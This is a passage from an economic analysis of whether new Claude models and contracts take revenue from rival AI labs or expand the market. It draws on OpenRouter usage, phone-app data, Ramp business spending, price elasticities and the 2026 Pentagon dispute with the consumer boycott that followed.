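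Demirer and colleagues plotted total use on OpenRouter, marked each major launch, and saw no unusual rise at any of them except Grok Code Fast 1. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash became the platform's biggest model. The chart fits two explanations. If total use would have followed the same trend without Gemini 2.0 Flash, all the tokens it handled would otherwise have gone to other models, and its launch didn't expand the market at all. But if successive launches produced most of the trend, total use would have grown more slowly without this one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash may have expanded the market a good deal.

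The method is also better at detecting fast switching than slow switching. A developer can move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by changing the model's name in the code, and many did so on the first day, which caused a sharp drop in the older model's use. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude may mean rewriting prompts and testing the results for weeks. MIT FutureTech mentions costly experimentation as one possible reason why so many users stay with old models even on OpenRouter, where swapping is easy. If switching between labs is slow, it slightly reduces a rival's growth over several months, and a 20-day window will probably miss it.

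### Fifteen launches on phone apps

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, studied consumers instead of developers. They used worldwide estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower for the iPhone and Android apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. For each of 15 major launches, they compared the 30 days before with the 30 days after. Total daily users rose every time, by 13.7% on average. They rose 8.2% around the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when ChatGPT also gained users, and 19.1% around the launch of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, when Claude also gained users. App revenue rose at every launch too, by 12% on average, but total downloads rose at only half of them.

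The study found little sign that the assistants took users from each other. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% during the study period, but its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million.

This is the numerical example on a larger scale. The figures imply a total market of about 500 million daily users by the end. With 89% of those, ChatGPT would have had about 50 million more than it did. It may have lost those 50 million to Gemini and the other apps, or those apps may have brought in people who would never have opened ChatGPT, in which case it lost nobody.

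The 13.7% also needs to be compared with the growth already under way. In the first quarter of 2025, ChatGPT alone gained an average of 1.2 million daily users every day, or about 36 million in 30 days. That is 7% of the 500 million users the whole market had reached by December, and a larger share of the much smaller market in the spring. The market would probably have grown strongly around any company's launch that quarter.

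The comparison is even weaker for Claude. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet launch doubled Claude's daily users, but it had so few that this could hardly affect the total. In December 2025 Claude had about 2.5 million daily users, half a percent of the market. If it had doubled from that size by taking every new user from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost well under 1% of its users, far less than it was gaining in a month. Unless Claude's share was many times larger in 2024, its new users can account for only a small part of the market's 8.2% growth.

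Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation, that a market's size predicts its later size whether or not anyone launches a model, and that launches close together can each get credit for the same growth. They think the pattern is more robust because it holds across all 15 launches. But in a market that grows almost continuously, nearly all 15 before-and-after comparisons would be positive even if no launch had any effect.

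### Overlapping launches, publicity and newcomers

Fifteen launches with 60-day windows add up to 900 days, and the whole study lasted about 975. Even if the launches had been evenly spaced, few days would have been left to show how fast the market grows without a launch. They were unevenly spaced, and some windows overlap heavily.

The same problem affects the two best-known cases in the OpenRouter studies. Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash 19 days before Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the "before" period for Claude contains almost all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's initial surge. Demirer and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as one of the models to check whether Claude had taken business from rivals. It is a poor comparison because its growth might have slowed at that point even without Claude.

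Press attention to a launch can raise a rival's numbers. The clearest example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes how it became financial news when shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Someone who became curious about AI because of those headlines might well have installed ChatGPT, in which case DeepSeek's launch would have expanded the market. A company that signs a contract with Anthropic without publicity would not expand the market in this way.

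New users of OpenRouter cause a different error. Suppose a developer who has been paying OpenAI directly opens an OpenRouter account to use Gemini 2.0 Flash instead. OpenRouter records new tokens for Google but no loss for OpenAI, because the lost usage was on OpenAI's own servers, where outside economists can't see it. Fradkin had to assume that nobody joined or left OpenRouter because of a launch, which is unlikely given that the platform grew fivefold in a few months. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while a single Microsoft service handled about 100 trillion in one quarter of that year. Much of the business that a new model could take from rivals is therefore outside OpenRouter.

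Phone data can also count the same person twice. Someone who keeps using ChatGPT and starts opening Claude on the same day counts once for each app, so the total number of daily users across apps rises by one although no new person has entered the market.

None of these counts measures money, which is needed to calculate d. Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. On OpenRouter, free tokens from Grok Code Fast 1 count the same as expensive ones, and prices on the platform have ranged from 2.5 cents to $45 per million tokens. If a developer who buys 10 million tokens at $10 per million switches to a model that costs $1 per million and uses 50 million tokens, token use quintuples while spending falls from $100 to $50. A chart of tokens would show the market expanding even though the labs' combined revenue from this developer had halved. The closest measure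 in these studies is the app revenue in Cohen and colleagues' data, but it excludes business contracts and API sales, which bring in much of Anthropic's revenue.

### Customers who use several models

A new model needn't take use away from an old one if customers keep both. In the Azure records, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with several models still put more than 90% of their use on one, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting and had not settled into using different models for different jobs.

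A firm that gives a new model 5% of its use has barely changed its spending, so multi-homing can be common even if the market grows very little. Multi-homing might also be the first stage of a switch. An OpenAI customer that tests Claude on 5% of its work in March and moves everything to Claude in September would seem to be only experimenting until it left.

The Azure figures also count models and not labs. A firm that used GPT-4o for hard tasks and a smaller OpenAI model for easy ones would be multi-homing by this measure while paying only OpenAI. Fradkin's evidence on apps is better in this respect, because he found individual apps using recent models from different labs, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. He could see only what each app did in total, though. An app might offer both models because half its users prefer each one, and then no single user is multi-homing. (Ramp's payment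 data show which US firms pay two labs.)

Using several assistants seems to be normal among consumers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that people routinely use two or three. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude. The paper suggests that they may still be looking for something better, which would mean they are switching labs rather than remaining customers of two.

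Larger companies seem to change labs less readily. According to industry figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. This matches the Claude launches on OpenRouter. In the same figures, however, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Since so few teams changed provider, a good part of that shift probably came from new spending that went to Anthropic first, or from companies that kept OpenAI but spent the increase in their budgets on Anthropic. Launch charts can't show whether OpenAI would otherwise have received that increase.

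### Evidence of switching from other methods

Economists can also estimate switching from changes in price. Lisk (2026) did this in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, using 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices of individual models rarely changed, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models, whose average prices varied more. The demand model, a nested logit, relaxes the plain logit's proportional assumption by allowing for easier switching within a group than between groups. The groups were open models, which anyone can download and run, and proprietary ones such as Claude and ChatGPT's models.

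Buyers switched much more within the groups than between them. When one product's price rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 0.126% on average, compared with 0.008% for a product in the other group. This suggests that money spent on Claude would otherwise more likely have gone to OpenAI, Google or xAI than to an open model from DeepSeek.

Lisk doesn't report diversion ratios, but the estimates imply that when a typical product's price rises slightly, roughly 87% of the tokens it loses would go to other products on OpenRouter, some of them from the same provider. The other 13% would go to the outside option. In this kind of model, the outside option's fraction is its market share (0.5) times the price coefficient (0.211), divided by the product's own price elasticity (0.784). If most of the 87% goes to rivals, diversion is substantial, whereas the launch charts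 show hardly any.

The 13% depends on Lisk's guess that the total market is twice OpenRouter's observed use, which is where the 0.5 comes from. The true size is unknown. The outside option may also include developers who leave OpenRouter and buy directly from OpenAI. For both reasons, 87% is not an estimate of d for Claude. It does show how much the answer can change when an economist asks where customers go after a price rise instead of whether rivals shrank after a launch.

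Surveys also show switching that the totals don't. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini had previously used ChatGPT as their main assistant, as had 5 of the 6 who switched to Grok and 6 of the 8 who switched to Mistral. Half of those who switched to DeepSeek came from ChatGPT and half from Claude and Gemini. These numbers can't be used to estimate d, because they are tiny and leave out everyone who had no assistant before. But they show how ChatGPT could lose people to every major rival and still grow, as long as newcomers outnumbered those who left.

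Investors have reacted to a launch as though it would take business from close competitors. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, priced not far below the best American models, shares in two other Chinese labs with competing open models fell by 35% (Zhipu) and 17% (MiniMax) in two days. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell 5%, and those tied to Anthropic about 2%. Taboga treats the figures as descriptive, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices in those days. Share prices also reflect fear of price cuts, not only fear of losing customers. Even so, the pattern resembles Lisk's, in that the closest substitutes lost the most.

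### From a launch to an ordinary purchase

The absence of sudden drops at rival labs rules out the idea that each new Claude model immediately draws large numbers of developers away from OpenAI, at least on OpenRouter in the first few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can't have taken half of its early use there from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's use would have visibly fallen. But the charts are consistent with almost any value of d for the smaller amount of business that was new to Anthropic, and a company signing its first Claude contract would be part of that new business.

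A launch affects rivals differently from a single purchase, so even a perfect measurement of a launch would not establish the effect of one buyer's contract. Some customers of a new model have a task that no earlier model did well enough, and their spending is new almost by definition. The same isn't true of a company that signs up for a model already on the market, unless it had never looked at what was available. Launches also prompt rivals to respond, which a $1 million contract is unlikely to do. After Kimi K3, American labs responded with rapid releases of their own, and such responses change everyone's sales in the following weeks.

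People who adopt a model within 20 days on OpenRouter also differ from other customers, because they are mostly developers who like to compare models and can switch easily. Fradkin accepts that his results don't describe ordinary consumers, who tend to stay with whatever they started with. He also expects many big companies to sign with one lab and use its models, sometimes with help from its engineers. If such a company chooses Anthropic, it may commit for several years, and OpenAI may lose the whole account.

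Researchers studying more than one buyer can address this problem by following the same customers over time. A record of what each developer spent with every lab would show whether new Claude customers spent less with OpenAI. Comparing them with similar developers who didn't adopt Claude would help show whether they also dropped a planned increase in OpenAI spending. Fradkin said in the podcast that he had begged OpenRouter's chief executive for individual data but had not yet received it. Payment records from companies and consumers' bank cards come closer to such a record because they track the same payer from month to month.

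## US companies that added Anthropic to OpenAI, 2025–2026

Ramp supplies company credit cards and software for paying bills, so its records show which AI labs a business pays and how much. Its AI Index counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. The first edition covered more than 30,000 US businesses (Ramp, 2025), and the current one covers more than 85,000 (Ramp, 2026).

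Many of these businesses are startups or technology firms, and Ramp concedes that its customers are more likely than others to buy AI. Kitson (2026) notes in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that the data omit large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. Official estimates of business AI adoption stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years, while Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives 46.6%. Ramp attributes the gap to a confusing question in the government's survey, but its own customer base probably explains some of it.

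The bias in Ramp's data probably favours Anthropic too. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that in March 2026, 80% of its venture-backed customers paid for AI, compared with 45% of those without venture capital or private equity backing. Anthropic led OpenAI by 66% to 59% among the venture-backed firms, although OpenAI was ahead in the whole sample. Ramp's data also exclude free accounts, employees' personal accounts, and much of Google's business, because many companies get Gemini through their Google Workspace plan.

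### Switching, adding or buying for the first time

In January 2026, Anthropic's adoption rate rose from 16.7% to 19.5% while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. In February, Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, asked whether Anthropic was growing at OpenAI's expense. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* gives his three possible explanations: businesses might be cancelling OpenAI and switching to Anthropic, keeping OpenAI and adding Anthropic, or buying AI for the first time and choosing Anthropic.

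Kharazian thought businesses were adding Anthropic rather than switching from OpenAI, because about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Each lab lost about 4% of its customers a month, and he reasoned that a wave of switching would have pushed OpenAI's rate higher. Sixteen percent of all businesses on Ramp paid both labs, up from 8% a year earlier. He concluded that the race was not zero-sum, "at least not yet", though he allowed that businesses might be trying a second lab before settling on one.

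The cancellation rates are consistent with more switching than he suggests. OpenAI had over twice as many customers as Anthropic, so the 4% who left in a month were about 1.5% of all businesses on Ramp. Anthropic lost about 0.7% of all businesses and still grew by 2.8 percentage points, so it must have signed up about 3.5%. If every business that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about four in ten of its new customers. Cancellation rates also don't count a business that cuts its OpenAI bill by 90% but remains a customer.

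By the same arithmetic, OpenAI signed up few new customers. It lost 1.5% of businesses but its adoption fell by only 0.9 points, so it signed up about 0.6%, roughly a sixth as many as Anthropic. If Anthropic was taking business from OpenAI, it would mostly have been by winning customers who would otherwise have signed up with OpenAI, and a cancellation rate doesn't count those.

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. *The Great AI Switching*, an unsigned dashboard of Ramp data, shows OpenAI's share of first-time buyers falling from 77% to 32% in the six months to February. On those figures, OpenAI got 45 fewer of every 100 new buyers than before, without any existing customer having to cancel. If those 45 would have bought AI anyway, most of their spending on Claude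 probably shifted from OpenAI, but if Claude persuaded them to buy, they expanded the market.

The test has the same gap for businesses that added Anthropic. The software company in the earlier example, which funded a quarter of its Claude spending by cutting its OpenAI spending, would appear in Ramp's records as a customer of both. Kharazian's three explanations describe what customers bought before, so they don't establish d, the share taken from rivals, which depends on what those customers would have bought if Anthropic had not been an option. Even if no business switched, OpenAI's sales might have grown much faster without Anthropic.

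### More switching by April

In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of businesses using either lab used both. Combining this figure with the two labs' April adoption rates gives a rough count of the businesses that paid only OpenAI, only Anthropic, or both.

| Share of all businesses on Ramp | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |
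| Both labs | 16% | 23% |
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |

Anthropic gained about 15 points in those three months. The simplest explanation is that 4.5 points came from businesses new to both labs, 7 from OpenAI customers that added Anthropic, and 3.5 from OpenAI customers that switched. In this breakdown, adding Anthropic was still the most common move, but it accounted for less than half of the growth, and switching accounted for almost a quarter. The share of Anthropic's customers that also paid OpenAI fell from 79% to about 66%.

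These are net changes, so they don't show how many businesses moved in opposite directions, and they depend on the assumption that the 52% refers to April. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. This seems to contradict the conclusion that businesses didn't switch, unless Ramp's figure includes businesses that used another vendor first and kept it. A similar measure on the dashboard does include them, because it is the share of customers who were using another provider first. It was 34% for Anthropic in February, down from 78% two years earlier.

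### Adoption up to October 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | nearly 56% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

The table begins with Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, when OpenAI's adoption fell 2.9 points. Kharazian also wrote that the lead might not last, because Claude users had faced outages and usage limits and OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply.

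OpenAI then seemed to recover very quickly. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) puts OpenAI's June rate at 39.5%, down 0.1 points from May. A rise from 32.3% in April to 39.6% in May would beat Anthropic's record monthly gain of 6.3 points in March. But Anthropic's published rate also jumped between April and May, from 34.4% to 41%. Two rivals are unlikely to have gained about 7 points each in the same month, so part of OpenAI's recovery is probably a change in the data. Ramp revises past months as late transactions arrive. If its April figure for OpenAI was too low, the calculation above overstates switching.

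OpenAI's later recovery was smaller but is easier to trust. Kitson reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Kharazian thought developers liked OpenAI's newest products, while the cost of Anthropic's top model, Fable, and its rules on keeping customers' data had put businesses off. In the monthly figures, OpenAI's one strong month was September, when its adoption rose 1.1 points and Anthropic's rose 0.2. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points while OpenAI stayed flat, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, gained 2.2 points that month and reached 6.3%. Both leading labs gained customers across the summer and early autumn, so OpenAI's recovery did not require Anthropic to shrink.

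### How much of the growth came from first-time buyers

The rise in overall adoption limits how many of Anthropic's new customers can have been new to AI. VentureBeat puts Anthropic's adoption below 8% in April 2025, so it rose at least 26 points to reach 34.4% a year later. Adoption of any provider rose by about 16 points, from 35% in March 2025 to 50.6% in April 2026. Even if every additional business paying for AI had chosen Anthropic, those businesses would account for only about 60% of Anthropic's growth, so the other 40% had to come from businesses that already paid an AI provider.

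The real fraction of Anthropic's growth that came from first-time buyers must be lower, because OpenAI won most of these buyers until the autumn of 2025. In the dashboard, Anthropic's share of first-time buyers was 21% in September 2025 and 65% in February 2026. If Anthropic won 21% of the rise in overall adoption up to September and 65% of the rise after that, it gained about 6 percentage points from first-time buyers, or a quarter of its growth.

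Both figures are based on net changes. If some businesses gave up AI during the year, the number of first-time buyers was larger than the rise in the total. For example, if businesses equal to 5% of the sample gave up AI, first-time buyers would make up 21% of the sample rather than 16%, and up to 80% of Anthropic's growth could in principle have come from them. Ramp's customer base was also growing, and new Ramp customers may already have been paying for AI elsewhere.

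Growth in overall adoption slowed as Anthropic grew faster. Overall adoption rose by about 9 points in the six months to September 2025, when Anthropic gained 5, and by less than 7 points in the following six months, when Anthropic gained 18. Faster overall growth would have been a better sign of market expansion. The slowdown suggests that Anthropic mostly found customers among businesses that were already buying AI or were about to. However, overall adoption jumped by 2.8 points in March 2026, the month of Anthropic's record gain. The businesses still without AI may also be the hardest to persuade, in which case growth would have slowed even more without Claude.

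OpenAI's adoption grew by only 0.3 points in the year to April 2026. If it had kept winning about three-quarters of new buyers and lost no existing customers, it would have ended about 12 points higher. That difference is a little under half of Anthropic's gain, and it gives a crude estimate of how many customers OpenAI lost to Anthropic. The estimate assumes that the new buyers would have bought AI even if Claude had not been available, which is the point in dispute.

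### A few hundred companies pay most of the bill

Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses, or at most 850 companies in a sample of 85,000, account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the top 1% of businesses paying for AI spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median business.

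One company in the top group therefore spends about as much as 625 median businesses of the same size. A rise of one percentage point in adoption adds 850 businesses, but if each spends the median amount, together they spend less than two companies in the top group. OpenAI could gain thousands of small customers and still lose revenue because three large ones moved their software engineers to Claude. Its revenue could also grow while it lost thousands of small customers.

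The average d depends on the same few companies. Suppose rivals would otherwise have received all the money that ordinary businesses spend on Claude, but only a quarter of what the top 1% spend on it. If the top 1% account for 80% of Claude's revenue, the average d is 40%. If the shares going to rivals were swapped between the two groups, it would be 85%. These averages are well to either side of the 67% break-even point from the $1 million contract, although the adoption rates could be identical in both cases.

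In June, 5.8% of AI-buying businesses paid for platforms that serve cheap open models. Of those, 93% also paid Anthropic and 86% also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the usual amount. Ramp infers that cheap models help these companies do more rather than spend less. But adoption figures can miss how companies divide their work among models, since a company can send half its routine work to a Chinese model and still count as an adopter of both American labs.

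Figures for the top group also change a lot after publication. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the group's monthly spending fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. By October, Ramp had raised the August figure to $8,568. The revision was larger than the reported fall, although August spending was still below July's.

### Falling prices in the autumn of 2026

By early September 2026, businesses on Ramp were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the drop to price cuts by the labs, including 80% off OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and to customers moving to cheaper models. Some companies made a mid-priced model the default for all staff. In its first month, Anthropic's costly Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought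 from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

Kharazian reports that prices fell a further 21% in the month before his November post, while total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. Spending on OpenAI tokens rose 2.1%, and spending on Anthropic tokens rose 0.5%. In June, by contrast, Fortune (2026) had reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023.

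The industry kept growing despite the slowdown on Ramp. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, to $16.96 billion, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), a post on an investor's blog. Most of that growth seems to have come early in the third quarter. SaaStr calculates from the run rate Anthropic gave for the end of July that revenue grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September. It thinks price cuts explain the slowdown better than summer holidays, which would have had to reduce spending far more than Christmas does.

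### What a price cut does to revenue

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one. At one, the extra use roughly cancels out the lower price.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand for open models on OpenRouter. Several hosting companies often sell the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare prices without comparing quality. Their simplest estimate, which adjusted only for the date and a few features such as speed, was 0.55. They considered it biased because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and adjusting for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11.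 The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be below one.

If one host cut its price by 21% while others didn't, an elasticity of 1.11 would mean about 30% more use and just under 3% more revenue for that host. Much of the new use would come from other hosts of the same model, some of it perhaps automatically, because OpenRouter's software can choose a host partly on price. When every seller cuts prices, customers have no reason to switch, and only new use can make up the lost revenue. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. If it were 0.5, a 21% cut by every seller would increase use by about 13% and reduce the labs' combined revenue by 11%.

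The October figures are consistent with an elasticity below one. If spending rose 1.65% while the average price fell 21%, use rose by about 29%. Attributing all of that rise to the lower price would give an elasticity of 1.07, close to the OpenRouter estimate. But use was already growing, and if it would have grown 10% at the old prices, the elasticity was about 0.7. This is only a rough check, because the spending total includes subscriptions while the price covers only tokens. Part of the price drop also came from customers choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

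The response may be larger over several years. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explained a doubling of spending by telling Fortune that AI was an example of the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Demirer and colleagues think this could happen with AI in the long run, because businesses take time to decide how to use it. The doubling is weak evidence for the paradox, though, because models also became far more capable over the same period.

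A buyer who worries about the labs' total revenue might see it fall even as the use of AI rises, if market elasticity is low. When Anthropic's success forces OpenAI to cut prices, OpenAI earns less from all its customers, including those that never considered Claude. A single contract is unlikely to change OpenAI's prices, but thousands of customers who credibly threaten to leave might. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI's growth to put similar pressure on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

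### Whether flat spending turns new sales into share shifts

When total spending is flat, new Claude sales come entirely out of rivals' revenue only if businesses would have spent the same total without them. Suppose businesses spend $100 million in September and $100 million in October, and $10 million of the October money goes to new Claude contracts. If they would have spent $100 million in October without those contracts, all $10 million came from other sellers. But if falling prices would otherwise have cut their October spending to $90 million, all $10 million is new spending.

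Flat spending best supports the inference if the cause is a fixed budget, because a company that can't exceed its AI budget has to take each dollar it adds for Claude from another AI product. There were signs of tighter budgets in 2026. Ramp reported in May that Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped their rankings of employees' token use and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code.

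When a company drops another AI product to pay for Claude, that product may not come from a frontier lab. Kharazian (2026) reports in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that image and video tools from companies such as Runway and Higgsfield were among the fastest-growing purchases on Ramp in the autumn. A company that replaces Runway with Claude keeps its AI budget flat but increases total spending on frontier labs.

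Total AI spending can also stay flat while a company adds new uses. Customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while engineering spending fell from its summer peak. If a company signs with Anthropic to run its first support chatbot, that spending may be entirely new even if lower engineering bills keep the company's total flat that month. At the median business, spending per employee still rose from $14.74 in August to $16.32 in October.

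Ramp's weekly token data look more like a shift in share from OpenAI to Anthropic. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, total token spending rose 8.9%, while Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% to 60.5% and OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. OpenAI lost about 41 cents for every extra dollar Anthropic received. But Kharazian's monthly figures show OpenAI's token spending growing faster than Anthropic's in October, so the 41 cents may reflect two unusual weeks. Ramp also warns that its token data come only from customers that use its tool for managing token spending, and are not representative of all AI spending on its platform.

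Even if a company moves all its work from OpenAI to Anthropic and the amount of work stays the same, OpenAI may lose less than a dollar for each dollar the company pays Anthropic. In early September, a million tokens cost an average of 90 cents at Anthropic and 48 cents at OpenAI. If the work took the same number of tokens at either lab, OpenAI would lose only 53 cents for each dollar spent on Claude, which is below the break-even point of 67 cents. At the late October prices of 61 and 46 cents, OpenAI would lose 75 cents. These averages cover different mixes of models, and one lab's model may need more tokens for the same job, so a buyer would get a better estimate by comparing actual quotes for the work.

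## Consumers who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

Most consumers pay a flat price, and the standard ChatGPT and Claude plans both cost $20 a month. Someone who cancels one to subscribe to the other moves the whole sum from OpenAI to Anthropic, so d is 1. At the end of February 2026, a dispute over military uses of AI led many people to say they would switch from ChatGPT to Claude. The dispute changed neither product's price nor its quality, so it tests whether customers who buy on principle take revenue from a rival.

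### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already a military supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites its 2024 partnership with the software company Palantir to supply US intelligence and defence agencies, and its July 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude in February 2026 and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. That label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with it.

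Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday and led on all phones by Monday. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March.

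Activists had already started QuitGPT, a campaign to leave ChatGPT, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The Pentagon agreement gave the campaign a second grievance and far more attention. QuitGPT recommended Claude, but also Google's Gemini and smaller privacy-focused services such as Lumo (Euronews, 2026). Its complaints were about politics, surveillance and weapons, and hardly about AI escaping human control, but the motive doesn't affect d.

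Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This resembles Amodei's Race to the Top. But OpenAI was also facing criticism from people who had never been its customers, so the boycott alone can't explain its response.

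### Pledges, deleted apps and cancelled subscriptions

The campaign's numbers grew quickly. TechRadar reported more than 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel a ChatGPT subscription. By early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine* later credited it with getting over four million people to cancel.

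If most of those four million were Americans who paid for ChatGPT, the claim is very hard to believe. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found that 2.4% of US consumers were paying OpenAI in April 2026. That is about 5 million people, using the conversion in Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026). If another four million had cancelled by then, OpenAI would have lost nearly half of its American subscribers in a few months. More likely, most people who signed lived elsewhere, had never paid, or didn't cancel.

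Sensor Tower estimated what people did with the apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes from one day to the next in the United States:

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
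| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | not given |

The most widely quoted figure was a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February. On Monday 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

Claude's percentage gains are large partly because it started with few users. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, a ratio that seems to be worldwide and may be smaller in America. At that ratio, the rise of about 27% in Claude's daily users over the three days equals less than half a percent of ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT's daily users fell by much more than that over the weekend, but most of the fall was probably the usual drop when people stop work, because its American daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its worldwide daily users rose 3% on the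 Monday.

Deleting the ChatGPT app doesn't cancel a subscription, and most people who delete it don't have one. In February, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying consumers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue and saves some computing, but it also loses a possible future subscriber.

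If that person then pays $20 a month for Claude, d is close to 0 and the market grows by almost the full $20, unless they had been about to start paying OpenAI. A newspaper would still describe them as someone who switched from ChatGPT on principle. Claude's subscription revenue in the app rose by 60% in two days, so some newcomers paid at once. Sensor Tower's figures don't show how many of them had been paying OpenAI.

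### Conscience, new models and advertising

The dispute almost certainly caused the sudden jump. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the same Saturday that uninstalls surged, and a gradual cause, such as a better Claude model, wouldn't produce that in a day. But not everyone who downloaded Claude was making a moral choice. Trump had just attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", and many people who had no objection to OpenAI must have first heard of Claude through the headlines.

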